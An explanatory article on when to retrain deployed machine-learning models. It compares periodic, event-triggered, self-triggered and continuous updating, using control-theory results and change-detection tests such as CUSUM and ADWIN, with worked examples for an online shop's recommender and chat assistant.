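# Event-triggered and periodic retraining of deployed models on user feedback

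## What can start an update of a deployed model?

Periodic and event-triggered retraining are two rules for deciding when to change a machine-learning model that people already use. Such a model computes its outputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a body of past examples. The weights stay fixed once the model goes into service, so the fit gets worse as tastes, prices and seasons change. *Staleness* is the loss in performance from serving a model that reflects older data. The remedy is an *update*, meaning any change to the weights of the model in service, from one small adjustment to retraining from scratch.

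In *periodic retraining*, the operator updates the model at fixed intervals, regardless of what has happened in between. In *event-triggered retraining*, the operator updates it when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Both need fresh examples, and for many products the cheapest source is *feedback*, which is what the operator can learn from users' reactions to the model's outputs.

The running example is an online shop with a recommender, a model that picks which products each visitor sees. The shop tracks the click rate, the share of displayed products that visitors click on. It could retrain the recommender every night, retrain it only when the click rate falls below a limit, or adjust the weights slightly after every click. Shops can also rent recommenders that retrain on a schedule. Amazon's service retrains fully every seven days by default, according to AWS's *Maintaining recommendation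 relevance*. Google's retail service retrains at least once a week and at most once a day, according to Google Cloud's *Manage models*.

### From a click to a new model

On Monday morning, the recommender shows a visitor a tent, and the shop logs the product, the visitor and the time. The visitor may or may not then react.

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the user gives deliberately, such as rating a tent four stars out of five. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which the operator infers a preference, such as clicking on the tent or buying it. Ratings are clear but scarce, because most users never give them. Clicks are recorded automatically but are harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be a slip, a purchase may be a gift, and a missing click may only mean that the visitor never saw the product. Operators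 of language models also have few ratings. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and gaze as a substitute. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for reactions in what users type next and found them a noisy training signal.

Implicit feedback can also be deliberate. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that some steer their feeds through behaviour that platforms treat as natural. A user might quickly skip videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping for something different.

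The shop next turns the reaction into a training example, a record of the inputs (visitor, product, time of day) with a label, "clicked" or "not clicked". At first, the shop can't tell a visitor who will never click from one who will click later. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe this problem for advertisements on Twitter, where a click may come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appears. One solution is to enter every displayed ad into training immediately as a non-click, and to enter it again as a click if the user clicks later. This keeps the model up to date, but it adds too many non-clicks, and the model underestimates the click rate unless the training method corrects for them. The other solution is to wait a fixed period before training on each example, but the model becomes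 outdated during the wait, and an ad clicked after the period is still labelled "not clicked".

The *feedback delay*, the time a shop must wait for a usable reaction, depends heavily on what the shop wants to predict. Clicks mostly come within seconds, but purchases can take days. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed ad clicks that led to purchases on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Immediate purchases made up only 40% of the value that those clicks brought in over seven days, and after a day more than 60% had come in. Refunds can come weeks after the purchase, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*. A late purchase changes a click's label from failure to success, and a late refund changes it back, so a shop that cares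 about goods its customers keep cannot fully trust last week's labels.

Once examples have been collected, a person or program has to decide whether to update the model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat this as a choice at every time step between retraining on the data so far and keeping the old model for another step. A *trigger* is the rule for making that decision from measurements. The *detection delay* is the time between the arrival of feedback that reflects a change and the decision to update. Updating on a schedule involves no detection, so the delay is the wait until the next scheduled date.

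After the decision to update, a program gathers and cleans recent data, sets some of it aside for testing, and trains a candidate model. The candidate must pass a set of tests, called a *release gate*, before it replaces the old model. *Pipeline latency* is the time from the decision to update until the new model is in service. The old model keeps answering users during this time. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) states that a retraining that starts at time t takes effect at t + T_retrain + T_deploy, where T_retrain and T_deploy are the numbers of steps that training and deployment take. In Dasari's simulations, no second retraining may start while one is under way.

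*Lag*, the time from a change in the world to a served model that reflects it, is the sum of the three parts:

lag = feedback delay + detection delay + pipeline latency

Suppose a cold spell begins on Monday at 9:00 and visitors stop clicking on sandals. The feedback delay is only a few seconds, but the shop averages its click rate over several hours to smooth out noise, so the average doesn't cross the limit that triggers retraining until 15:00. Training and tests take three hours, so the new model goes into service at 18:00, nine hours after the cold spell began. A shop that retrains every night at 2:00 would have its new model at 5:00 on Tuesday, after 20 hours. If the cold spell had begun at midnight, nightly retraining would have taken only five hours to produce a new model and might well have been faster than the trigger, but the model would have had just two hours of cold-weather clicks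 to train on. Under either rule, retraining soon after a change uses mostly data from before it, unless the operator discards the older data, so one update may not be enough.

### Training a model and releasing it

Operators decide separately whether to train a model and whether to release it, and they often train one that they don't release. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, describes typical checks before release. The operator compares the new model with the current one on test data, and checks that it performs consistently across segments such as customer regions, because average performance can improve while performance in one region gets worse. The new model must also work with the serving software. The operator then tries it on live traffic, for instance by showing some users the old model's outputs and others the new one's. The pipeline should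 also check incoming data before training, and stop if fields are missing or unexpected so that people can investigate.

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,000 pipelines at Google that had trained more than 450,000 models in about four months. Only one in four or five of those models reached users. The average gap between two released models was about 40 hours, some 15 hours longer than the gap between two trained ones. A new model may fail to beat the current one or fail a check, or the release mechanism may limit how often new models go out. The study looked for a dominant cause and found none; changes in the data were about as large before released models as before unreleased ones. Analysing and validating data and models took about 35% of all computation, more than training did, even though only about half of the pipelines had validation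 steps that could block a release.

The question "how often does the shop retrain?" is therefore ambiguous. If the shop retrains its recommender every night but the new model passes the gate only every fourth night, the shop pays for nightly training while its visitors get an update every four days.

### How the world changes

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between inputs and the correct or preferred outputs, such as when the same visitor sees the same product but reacts differently. It differs from a change in the inputs alone, although usage varies and Google Cloud applies the term to both. If more visitors arrive from Norway but Norwegians click as they did before, the recommender may still work equally well. Dasari found that 190 of the 428 features in a public dataset of transactions for fraud detection had shifted clearly between the earlier and later halves,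 but the model's performance did not consistently fall.

Drift also varies in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) suggests measuring speed by the number of examples that pass before the new pattern is fully in place. Abrupt drift happens all at once. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a woman who suddenly reads about meat prices in New Zealand because she has to write an article on them. Gradual drift takes longer, as when the same reader turns to property news more and more as her wish to buy a flat grows. Early in a gradual drift, the few examples of the new pattern look much like noise, which makes it hard to say when a trigger should fire.

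In recurring drift, an old pattern comes back, as when people read business news on weekdays and sport at the weekend. If the weekend pattern lasts two days and the lag is three, the model that fits weekends goes into service on Tuesday, after the weekend pattern has ended. A model that has lost the old pattern also has to relearn it each time it returns.

### What sets the update off

According to Google Cloud, retraining can start at a person's request or be triggered automatically by a schedule, the arrival of new data, a fall in the model's performance, or a shift in the data's distribution. In *Modyn*, a paper on an open-source system for retraining models as their data grow, Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023) wrote that humans still drove most pipelines.

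Periodic retraining needs no measurements, and staff know in advance when a new model is coming. But the date doesn't depend on whether the model needs retraining. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) argues that retraining on a schedule can happen too early, which uses computation and validation work and disrupts users, or too late, which lets bad predictions accumulate.

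Event-triggered retraining starts an update based on a measurement. In Böther and colleagues' system, this can be the amount of new data, the model's performance, or the output of a drift detector, a statistical test for whether the data have changed. The amount of data is the crudest of these, since a hundred thousand new clicks may contain nothing new. The other two can produce a *false alarm*, in which the trigger fires although nothing relevant has changed. For example, the shop's click rate might fall for an afternoon because its pages load slowly, which retraining the recommender would not fix. Operators can limit the resulting updates with a *minimum interval*, the shortest time allowed between two updates, or an *update budget*, a cap on the number of updates or the amount of computation over a period. They must still choose the limit, and *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent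 for model retraining* (2026) warns that a setting that works under one set of conditions can trigger updates too often or too rarely under another.

Self-triggered retraining is a less familiar option that comes from control engineering. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017) explains that an event-triggered controller acts when a measured condition is met, so a sensor has to monitor that condition all the time. A self-triggered controller computes the time of its next action in advance, using the last measurement and a mathematical model of the system to work out how long it can safely wait. *Event-triggered and self-triggered stabilization of distributed networked control systems* (2011) describes this method in detail. For the shop, this would mean setting the next retraining date at the end of each retraining, perhaps ten days ahead in quiet February and two days ahead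 in December. The shop could plan around these dates and would not need to monitor anything in between. However, it would need a decent forecast of how fast the recommender goes stale, and it would miss any unexpected change between dates. A cautious forecast can also lead to extra retraining, as *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) notes that conservative estimates of the safe waiting time lead to more control actions than event-triggering needs.

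In continuous updating, each new example or small batch triggers an *incremental update*, a small adjustment of the weights, without a separate decision to start it. The detection delay almost disappears, but a single click moves the weights so little that the model reflects a change only after many clicks. Böther and colleagues call retraining on every new example impractical in production, because each new model typically has to pass extensive and expensive checks before release. An operator who updates continuously therefore has to either check only some versions of the model or monitor the live results and return to an earlier version when problems appear.

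The types can be combined. Google Cloud's retail service sets a minimum of a day and a maximum of a week between retrainings, and it lets a shop pause retraining after importing bad data. Incremental updates can also run between full retrainings.

Recommendations can change without an update to the model. In Google's service the underlying model typically retrains daily, but Google Cloud's *recommendations onboarding checklist* describes a layer on top that takes account of what a shopper did in the last few minutes. Someone who puts hiking boots in the basket can see socks on the next page without any change to the weights, because the recent clicks are inputs to the model. AWS also adds new products to some recommendations between retrainings, and says that the model does not learn from users' behaviour when it does so.

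The choice among these rules depends on lag, the effort and risk of each update, oscillation, and adversarial timing. Lag determines how long visitors go on seeing recommendations that suit last week's tastes. Each update takes computation, staff time and testing, and could result in a bad release, so the shop has to weigh these against what it loses by keeping a stale model. The model may oscillate because its recommendations influence what visitors click, so each update alters the data for the next one. A seller who knows or guesses when the shop retrains may also send fake clicks just beforehand, or send enough of them to trigger an update.

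## Why can a trigger need fewer updates than a schedule?

Since the 1960s, control engineers have asked whether a controller should act at fixed times or only when a measurement has moved far enough. Bernhardsson and Åström (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, solved the simplest case exactly, and Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) returned to it in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*. Their mathematics applies to retraining if the quantity under control is the gap between the served model and the world. The proofs hold for idealised systems, so the two approaches have to be compared on learning systems by separate measurement.

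### The random-walk comparison

Let x be the served model's error, or how far users' tastes have moved from what the model reflects. In the simplest case x follows a random walk, so it is always equally likely to move up or down, whatever it did before. An update immediately resets x to zero. If the variance of x then grows by 1 per day, the average of x² after t days without another update is t. The typical distance from zero is therefore √t, which is two after four days and three after nine. The measure of performance is the mean squared error, the average of x² over time.

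Under a schedule with interval h, the expected value of x² rises linearly from 0 just after an update to h just before the next one, so its average is h/2.

A trigger instead updates the model whenever x reaches a limit, +d or −d. The expected value of x² grows by one per day, and x² equals d² when the trigger fires, so the average interval between updates must be d² days. To find the error, one needs to know how much time x spends at each distance from zero. Every walk starts at zero and ends at a limit, so x spends most of its time near zero and very little near the limits. Bernhardsson and Åström show that the probability density is a triangle, (d − |x|)/d², and averaging x² over that triangle gives d²/6. Writing h for the average interval d², the two errors are:

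schedule: h/2

trigger: h/6

At the same average rate of updates, the trigger's mean squared error is a third of the schedule's, and the trigger needs a third as many updates for the same error. For example, a schedule that updates every two days has a mean squared error of 1, and a trigger has the same error when it updates every six days on average.

A trigger can need fewer updates because x follows a random walk, and a schedule updates regardless of how far x has moved. When a scheduled update arrives, there is a 38% chance that x is within half its typical distance from zero, in which case the update corrects very little. There is also a 5% chance that x is more than twice its typical distance away, in which case users have probably had a bad model for some time. A trigger avoids both cases.

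The headline ratio in the 1999 paper is 4.7 because its periodic controller has a second disadvantage. It measures x and then applies a constant push until the next measurement, a method called sample-and-hold. Each correction therefore takes a whole interval, and the leftover error adds about 0.29h to the unavoidable h/2. The total of 0.79h is 4.7 times h/6 (exactly 3 + √3 times). The event-based controller in the same paper removes the error with one instantaneous kick. When Bernhardsson and Åström gave the periodic controller the same kick, the ratio fell to 3. Replacing an old model with a new one resembles the kick, so 3 is the relevant ratio for retraining.

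### Adding a cost per update

So far both rules have used the same number of updates. An operator who pays for each update can choose how many to make. Suppose an update costs c, measured in the same units as one day of squared error. The average daily cost is then the error plus c/h:

schedule: h/2 + c/h, which is lowest at h = √(2c), where it equals √(2c)

trigger: h/6 + c/h, which is lowest at h = √(6c), where it equals √(2c/3)

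The best trigger updates the model 1.73 times less often than the best schedule, and its total cost is 1.73 times lower. If c is 8, the best schedule updates every 4 days and costs 4 a day, while the best trigger updates every 6.9 days on average and costs 2.3 a day. The threefold advantage shrinks to its square root, 1.73, because the operator takes part of it as fewer updates and part as lower error. Under either rule, the best interval grows with the square root of the cost of an update, so cutting that cost to a quarter only halves the interval.

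### Predictable and unpredictable change

The factor of 3 is specific to the random walk. If x instead grows by the same amount v every day, as demand for sunscreen roughly might in spring, a trigger with limit d fires exactly every d/v days, so it is a schedule. Both rules have a mean squared error of v²h²/3, and the operator gains nothing from measuring x.

Real change probably combines steady drift with a random walk. If the drift between two updates is about three times the typical random movement, the ratio is about 1.4. A drift no larger than the random movement barely reduces the trigger's advantage.

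At the opposite extreme, tastes stay constant for weeks and then shift suddenly about once a month. A trigger that detects each shift immediately needs one update a month and leaves no error apart from delays. A monthly schedule leaves the model wrong for about half a month after each shift. The trigger's advantage therefore depends on how unpredictable the timing of the change is, so a shop whose sales follow the calendar has less to gain than one whose customers follow fashions.

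Bernhardsson and Åström also tested errors that tend to grow by themselves and errors that tend to shrink. The trigger had the lower error in both cases. Its advantage was largest when errors tended to grow and the intervals between updates were long, because an error that drifts away early in a long interval has time to become large before the next scheduled update.

### Adding pipeline latency

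A new model reflects the world as it was when the update began. If the pipeline takes L days, the walk adds L to the expected squared error by the time the model goes into service. This happens under both rules, so the error becomes h/2 + L for the schedule and h/6 + L for the trigger. With h = L = 1, the errors are 1.5 and 1.17, and their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.29.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that a second update can start while the first is still in the pipeline. Many operators have only one pipeline per model, so the trigger has to stay off until the running update is finished. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, solved this case for a sensor that sends measurements of a random walk over a channel that carries one message at a time. If the walk is already past the limit when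 a message arrives, the sensor sends the next one immediately. Otherwise it waits until the walk gets there. Applying their formula to a constant latency of one day gives these errors:

| Average days between updates | Schedule's error | Trigger's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

In the first row, the pipeline is never idle because the trigger fires as soon as each update ends, so the trigger behaves exactly like the schedule. Latency matters much less when updates are rare. For a shop with a three-hour pipeline and roughly weekly updates, the ratio is still about 2.8.

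Sun and colleagues proved that running the pipeline continuously is almost never best, even when updates are free. With a latency of one day, updating back to back gives an error of 1.5, while waiting for the walk to reach a well-chosen limit gives about 1.40 with only one update every 1.6 days. An update that starts when little has changed achieves little, and it occupies the pipeline when the next real change comes.

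Sun and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a limit on the current error gives the lowest error at a given average rate among all rules that decide from past and present measurements. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023) extends this result to a channel whose condition varies, so that some messages may fail. Retraining can fail in a similar way, because a candidate model may not pass the release gate. An operator in that position would still want a limit on the error, but its best value would be different.

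### Limits that move, and triggers that never stop

A fixed limit suits an error that random shocks keep disturbing. In many control problems, however, the controller has to bring a system to a target and hold it there. In 2007 the control theorist Paulo Tabuada published a trigger for this task whose limit depends on the system's state. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) explains the design step by step.

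It starts from a controller that would work if it could update its output continuously. The designer also needs a Lyapunov function V, a quantity like stored energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling under the continuous controller. A real controller acts on its last measurement, which gets out of date. Let x now be the distance from the target, and e the difference between the last measurement and the current state. Then

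rate of change of V ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|e|)

where α and γ are functions that increase from zero. The first term is the progress that the controller would make with fresh information, and the second is the most harm that stale information can do. Tabuada's trigger fires when γ(|e|) reaches σα(|x|), where σ is a constant between 0 and 1. The harm therefore never cancels more than a fraction σ of the progress, and V keeps falling.

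Suppose a cart moves towards a target at a speed equal to its last measured distance, and the trigger fires when the measurement error e reaches half the current distance x (σ = 0.5). The cart starts one metre away and moves at one metre per second. After a third of a second it is two thirds of a metre away and the measurement is off by one third, so the trigger fires and the speed drops to two thirds of a metre per second. The trigger fires again after another third of a second, when the cart is four ninths of a metre away. The cart keeps slowing as it approaches the target, with three updates a second. A fixed error limit of ten centimetres would cause many more updates at the start, when precision hardly matters, and would in general leave the cart near the target without settling on it.

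If a shrinking limit reaches zero while the system is still moving, the trigger requires infinitely many updates in a finite time. Engineers call this *Zeno behaviour*, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite run into infinitely many steps. Nowzari and colleagues give the example of gaps of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on between updates. These add up to only about 1.64, so no update happens after that time and the mathematics no longer describes the system. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, which avoids Zeno behaviour in the strict sense, but they eventually become too short for any hardware. A usable design therefore needs a proof that the gaps never fall below some positive *minimum interval*. For the cart, that interval is σ/(1 + σ), or a third of a second.

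Tabuada's trigger guarantees a positive minimum interval between updates under his assumptions, but some plausible variants do not. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* notes that a trigger that fires whenever V stops falling fast enough can produce Zeno behaviour, which is infinitely many updates in a finite time. Nowzari and colleagues describe how this can happen when a group of agents, such as robots, tries to agree on a common value. An agent that already agrees with its neighbours has a limit of zero, so as soon as one neighbour moves, the trigger requires that agent to update continuously.

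Retraining takes time, so a deployed model can't literally show Zeno behaviour (infinitely many updates in a finite time), but a trigger can still keep firing indefinitely. Suppose a shop retrains its recommender whenever its click rate is below 4%. A competitor opens, and the rate settles at 3.5% whatever the recommender shows. The trigger then fires again as soon as each update finishes. A minimum interval between updates limits the wasted retraining, but the shop would need another way to detect that 4% has become unreachable.

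An operator might want a minimum interval between updates even without this danger, because triggers produce irregular workloads. In the random walk with a fixed limit, about 9% of the gaps between updates are shorter than a quarter of the average and 11% are longer than twice the average. Ruling out the short gaps keeps most of the trigger's advantage. If the minimum interval is half the average interval, and pipeline latency is negligible, the schedule's error is still 2.4 times the trigger's. If the minimum is a fifth of the average, the ratio is nearly 3, as it is without a minimum.

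*Periodic event-triggered control* ensures a minimum interval between updates more simply. The controller checks the condition only at fixed times and acts only if it is met. The shop could compute its click rate every night at 2:00 and retrain only if the rate is below the limit. Updates would then be at least a day apart, and nobody would have to monitor the rate between checks. Detection can take longer, however, since a change just after 2:00 goes unnoticed until the next check, almost a day later. Bernhardsson and Åström found the resulting loss negligible as long as checks are much more frequent than updates. If the limit is so tight that nearly every check leads to an update, the rule is effectively a schedule.

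### When schedules do better

The random-walk result concerns one error and one observer who sees all of it. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2022) studied many agents sharing the task in *Analysis of Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus for a Single-Integrator Multi-Agent System*. Each agent has a number that follows its own random walk, and the group tries to keep all the numbers equal. An agent can see only its own number. Under a trigger, an agent broadcasts its number when it has moved by a set amount since the last message, and all the others jump to that value. Under a schedule, one agent broadcasts at fixed times. Meister and colleagues proved that beyond a certain number of agents, the schedule has the lower error at the same average rate of messages.

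In *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to groups in which some pairs of agents have no direct link, assuming that messages still spread through the group without delay. Their simulations put the turning point between about 30 and 55 agents. In small groups below that point, the trigger clearly did better. Changing the limit can't move the turning point, because it multiplies the errors under both rules by the same factor.

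The proof also shows why the advantage is lost in a large group. In a group of 50, a message means that one agent has strayed, and it carries almost no information about the other 49. For those 49, the reset comes at a random time, and random intervals are worse than equal ones. If intervals alternate between one day and three days, the mean squared error of a random walk is 1.25, compared with 1 for a reset every two days, because the long intervals add more error than the short ones remove.

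Meister and Allgöwer (2023) found in *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling* that cooperation was not the cause. They studied n independent random walks that a single controller tries to keep near zero. If the controller resets all the walks whenever the largest reaches a limit, the schedule does better from about 40 walks onwards in their simulations. If it resets them when the sum of their squares reaches a limit, the trigger does better for every n. Its error is then n/(n + 2) times that of the schedule, which is a third for one walk, 83% for ten and 98% for a hundred. The advantage shrinks because the sum of many independent squared errors grows almost steadily, so the controller can estimate it from elapsed time nearly as well as by measuring it.

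A trigger's advantage over a schedule can shrink when a model serves many kinds of users. For a shop with a hundred product categories, one alarm on the total error works better than a separate alarm for each category, any of which can set off a full retraining. But if tastes in the categories move independently, even the single alarm beats a schedule by only 2%. When a cold spell or a recession shifts all the categories together, they behave more like a single random walk, and the trigger keeps its advantage.

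Schedules can also do better because they avoid congestion. *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* (Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer, 2023) studies agents that communicate over one channel, where overlapping messages are lost. A schedule prevents collisions by giving every message its own slot, but triggered messages can start at any moment. If a fraction p of them fail, the failures add h·p/(1 − p) to the error of each pair of agents. At p = 1/3 this equals h/2, which is the schedule's whole error apart from transmission delay. The schedule therefore does better once more than a third of the triggered messages collide, however well they are timed. It did better with any number of agents if the network was busy enough, and at any level of traffic if the group was large enough. Something similar could happen in a company whose models share training machines. A sudden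 event might set off dozens of triggers within an hour, and the resulting queue would delay every update, whereas scheduled retraining can be spread over the week.

A trigger is not automatically better than a schedule, so some control theorists look for *consistent* triggers, which provably perform at least as well as a schedule with the same average rate. Meister and colleagues credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Antunes and Khashooei. The fixed limit is consistent for a single random walk. The rule in which each agent watches only its own number is not consistent for large groups, and Meister and Allgöwer left open whether any decentralised rule of that kind is consistent.

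Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Distributed Event-Triggered Consensus Control of Discrete-Time Linear Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a different guarantee, a limit on how much worse a triggered group may perform than one that communicates at every time step. They divide the permitted loss among the agents and design triggers that keep each agent within its share, because no single agent can measure the whole group's performance. This limits the harm from sending fewer messages, but it doesn't establish that a schedule with equally few messages would do worse.

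### Which assumptions fail for retraining?

The controller in these proofs measures the error directly, but a shop can't measure the distance between its recommender and its visitors' tastes. It has to infer this from clicks, which are noisy and sometimes late, so a trigger can fire by chance or miss a real change. The threefold advantage assumes that neither happens.

The proofs also assume that each update resets the error to zero, whereas a retrained model starts with some error because its data are limited and partly old. If this starting error is the same on average under both rules and unrelated to later changes, then, like latency, it adds the same constant to the squared error of each. With an average interval of two days and a starting squared error of 1, the total is 2 for the schedule and 1.33 for the trigger, a ratio of 1.5. This calculation assumes that the trigger reacts only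 to changes since the last update. A trigger that reacts to the total error could fire immediately after an update, even if retraining had reduced the error as much as possible.

Finally, these proofs all assume that the controller's actions don't affect the random walk, as Sun and colleagues state explicitly. But a recommender influences what its visitors click, so the measurement that triggers an update can be partly a result of the previous update.

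## How can user feedback show that an update is due?

An operator who has only users' reactions must judge whether the model has got worse or more unhappy users than usual happened to respond. Suppose the online shop also runs a chat assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions in about 20,000 conversations a day. Customers can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down when it ends. About 1% do, so the shop gets about 200 ratings a day, of which 80% are thumbs up. One day that share falls to 77% and stays there.

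### A limit on the recent error rate

The simplest trigger averages the last n ratings. If a thumbs down counts as 1 and a thumbs up as 0, the average is an error rate, and the trigger fires when

error rate over the last n ratings > p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₀ is the normal error rate, 0.20, and the square root is the typical size of chance fluctuations in the average. With n = 1,000, the limit is 23.8%. If the error rate is still normal, the average exceeds this limit by chance in roughly one check in 500. But if the assistant's true error rate has risen to 23%, the average exceeds the limit in fewer than three checks out of ten.

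A longer window has less noise. With n = 10,000, the limit drops to 21.2%, and the average typically crosses it about 4,000 ratings, or 20 days, after the fall in satisfaction. But a longer window reacts more slowly to large changes, because old ratings dilute the new ones. If a faulty release raised the error rate to 50%, the short window's average would cross its limit after about 130 ratings and the long window's after about 400.

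*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes several refinements. RDDM, for instance, compares the current error rate with the lowest so far and signals a warning at one limit and drift at a higher one. EDDM measures the distance between successive errors, which helps with gradual drift but produces more false alarms when the data are noisy. EDDM also stores the examples that arrive after a warning, so that retraining can use data from the period of change.

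The rule above treats p₀ as known, though the shop has to estimate it from earlier ratings, which are noisy too. A more realistic calculation compares an older window with a newer one of the same size. Each needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

ratings, where p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77. The number z₁ sets the false-alarm rate. It is 3.09 for a one-sided rate of 0.1%, at which one comparison in a thousand reports a fall that hasn't happened. The number z₂ sets the chance of catching a real fall, and is 0.84 for a chance of 80%. The answer is about 5,800 ratings in each window. Since customers rate only 1% of conversations, each window has to span about 580,000 conversations, which takes this shop 29 days. The size of the fall matters a great deal because the formula squares it. A fall to 70% needs only about 570 ratings per window, and a fall of 1.5 points needs about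 23,000.

### Adding up small excesses

A window discards everything older than n ratings. The *CUSUM* test (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the usual form:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − K), and the trigger fires when Uᵢ > H

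Here xᵢ is the latest observation and μ₀ its normal average. K is half the smallest change the operator wants to catch quickly. For the chat assistant, μ₀ = 0.20 and K = 0.015, so a thumbs down adds 0.785 to the total and a thumbs up subtracts 0.215. While satisfaction is at 80%, the total loses 0.015 per rating on average and keeps falling back to zero. At 77%, it gains 0.015 per rating on average and climbs until it passes H.

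The limit H sets the trade between false alarms and detection delay. A standard approximation gives these averages for the shop, starting from a total of zero when satisfaction falls:

| Average gap between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ratings (50 days) | 900 ratings (4½ days) |
| 100,000 ratings (16 months) | 1,700 ratings (8½ days) |
| 1,000,000 ratings (14 years) | 2,500 ratings (12½ days) |

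The middle row corresponds to an H of about 31. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about four days of delay, so a team with expensive retraining can set a high limit.

The same exchange rate holds in general. Let γ be the average number of observations before a false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the average run length. As γ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

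ln γ / D

D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence for the change that one new observation provides. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts Lorden's 1971 proof that CUSUM reaches this bound. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) reports George Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's measure of worst-case delay. Both results assume that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change.

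The formula shows why detecting a change from ratings is so slow. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and estimates D at 3.5 per token (a word or part of one), so a detector needs very few tokens. For a fall from 80% to 77%, D is 0.0027 per rating, over a thousand times smaller. For changes this small, however, the formula overestimates how many ratings are needed, because it becomes accurate only when false alarms are far rarer. For γ = 100,000, it gives 4,200 ratings, compared with 1,700 in the table.

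CUSUM also compares well with the two-window test. If the shop ran the two-window test after every 5,800 new ratings, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean an average of one false alarm per 5.8 million ratings. A CUSUM test that averages the same number of false alarms detects the fall after about 3,200 ratings. Part of this advantage comes from assuming the shop knows the old error rate exactly.

That assumption causes trouble in practice. Researchers on concept drift mostly call the test *Page-Hinkley*, and Franck and colleagues point out that its formula is equivalent to CUSUM. In quality control, engineers fix μ₀ in advance from a target or a preliminary sample. Users of Page-Hinkley usually set it to the average of all observations so far, including those after the change, so the baseline rises with the error rate. Once the assistant has as many ratings from after the fall as from before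 it, the baseline is 21.5%, and the total stops rising on average. If the total hasn't passed H by then, it probably never will.

### A window that sets its own length

The shop has to choose n for a rolling average and K for CUSUM before it knows what kind of change is coming. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN to avoid guessing a time scale. ADWIN adds each new rating to a window and considers ways of cutting that window into an older part with n₀ ratings and a newer part with n₁. It reports a change if the two error rates differ by more than

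ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ is the permitted false-alarm probability. It then discards the older part. During quiet periods the window grows, which lets ADWIN find smaller changes, and after a change it shrinks to the recent data, which the operator can use for retraining.

The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of n independent observations can be from its true value, using only their range. Bifet and Gavaldà could therefore prove bounds on both false alarms and missed changes without assuming a particular distribution. But with a bound this general, detecting a small change takes many ratings. With δ = 0.001, a three-point difference exceeds ε only when each part holds about 21,000 ratings. If a million stable ratings came before the fall, about 12,000 new ones are enough, but that is still 60 days of ratings at the shop.

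Tests on artificial data are a poor guide to choosing a detector. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* compared five detectors that monitor whether the error rate stays within limits. One of them, FTDD, scored highest on artificial data with abrupt changes but lowest on two real datasets, one of electricity prices and one of network traffic.

### Why repeated checks need sequential tests

The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the two-window example applies to a single comparison. A service large enough to make an independent comparison every day would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking one growing sample after every rating, with a limit of three standard deviations each time, is worse because chance will eventually push the average over the limit even if nothing changes.

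A *sequential test* sets the error rate for the whole run of checks. ADWIN does this with the n inside its logarithm, which raises the limit as the number of places to cut the window grows. CUSUM controls the average gap between false alarms, but an average gap of 100,000 ratings still leaves an almost 10% chance of a false alarm in any given 10,000. An operator who finds that too risky can use a test that caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does.

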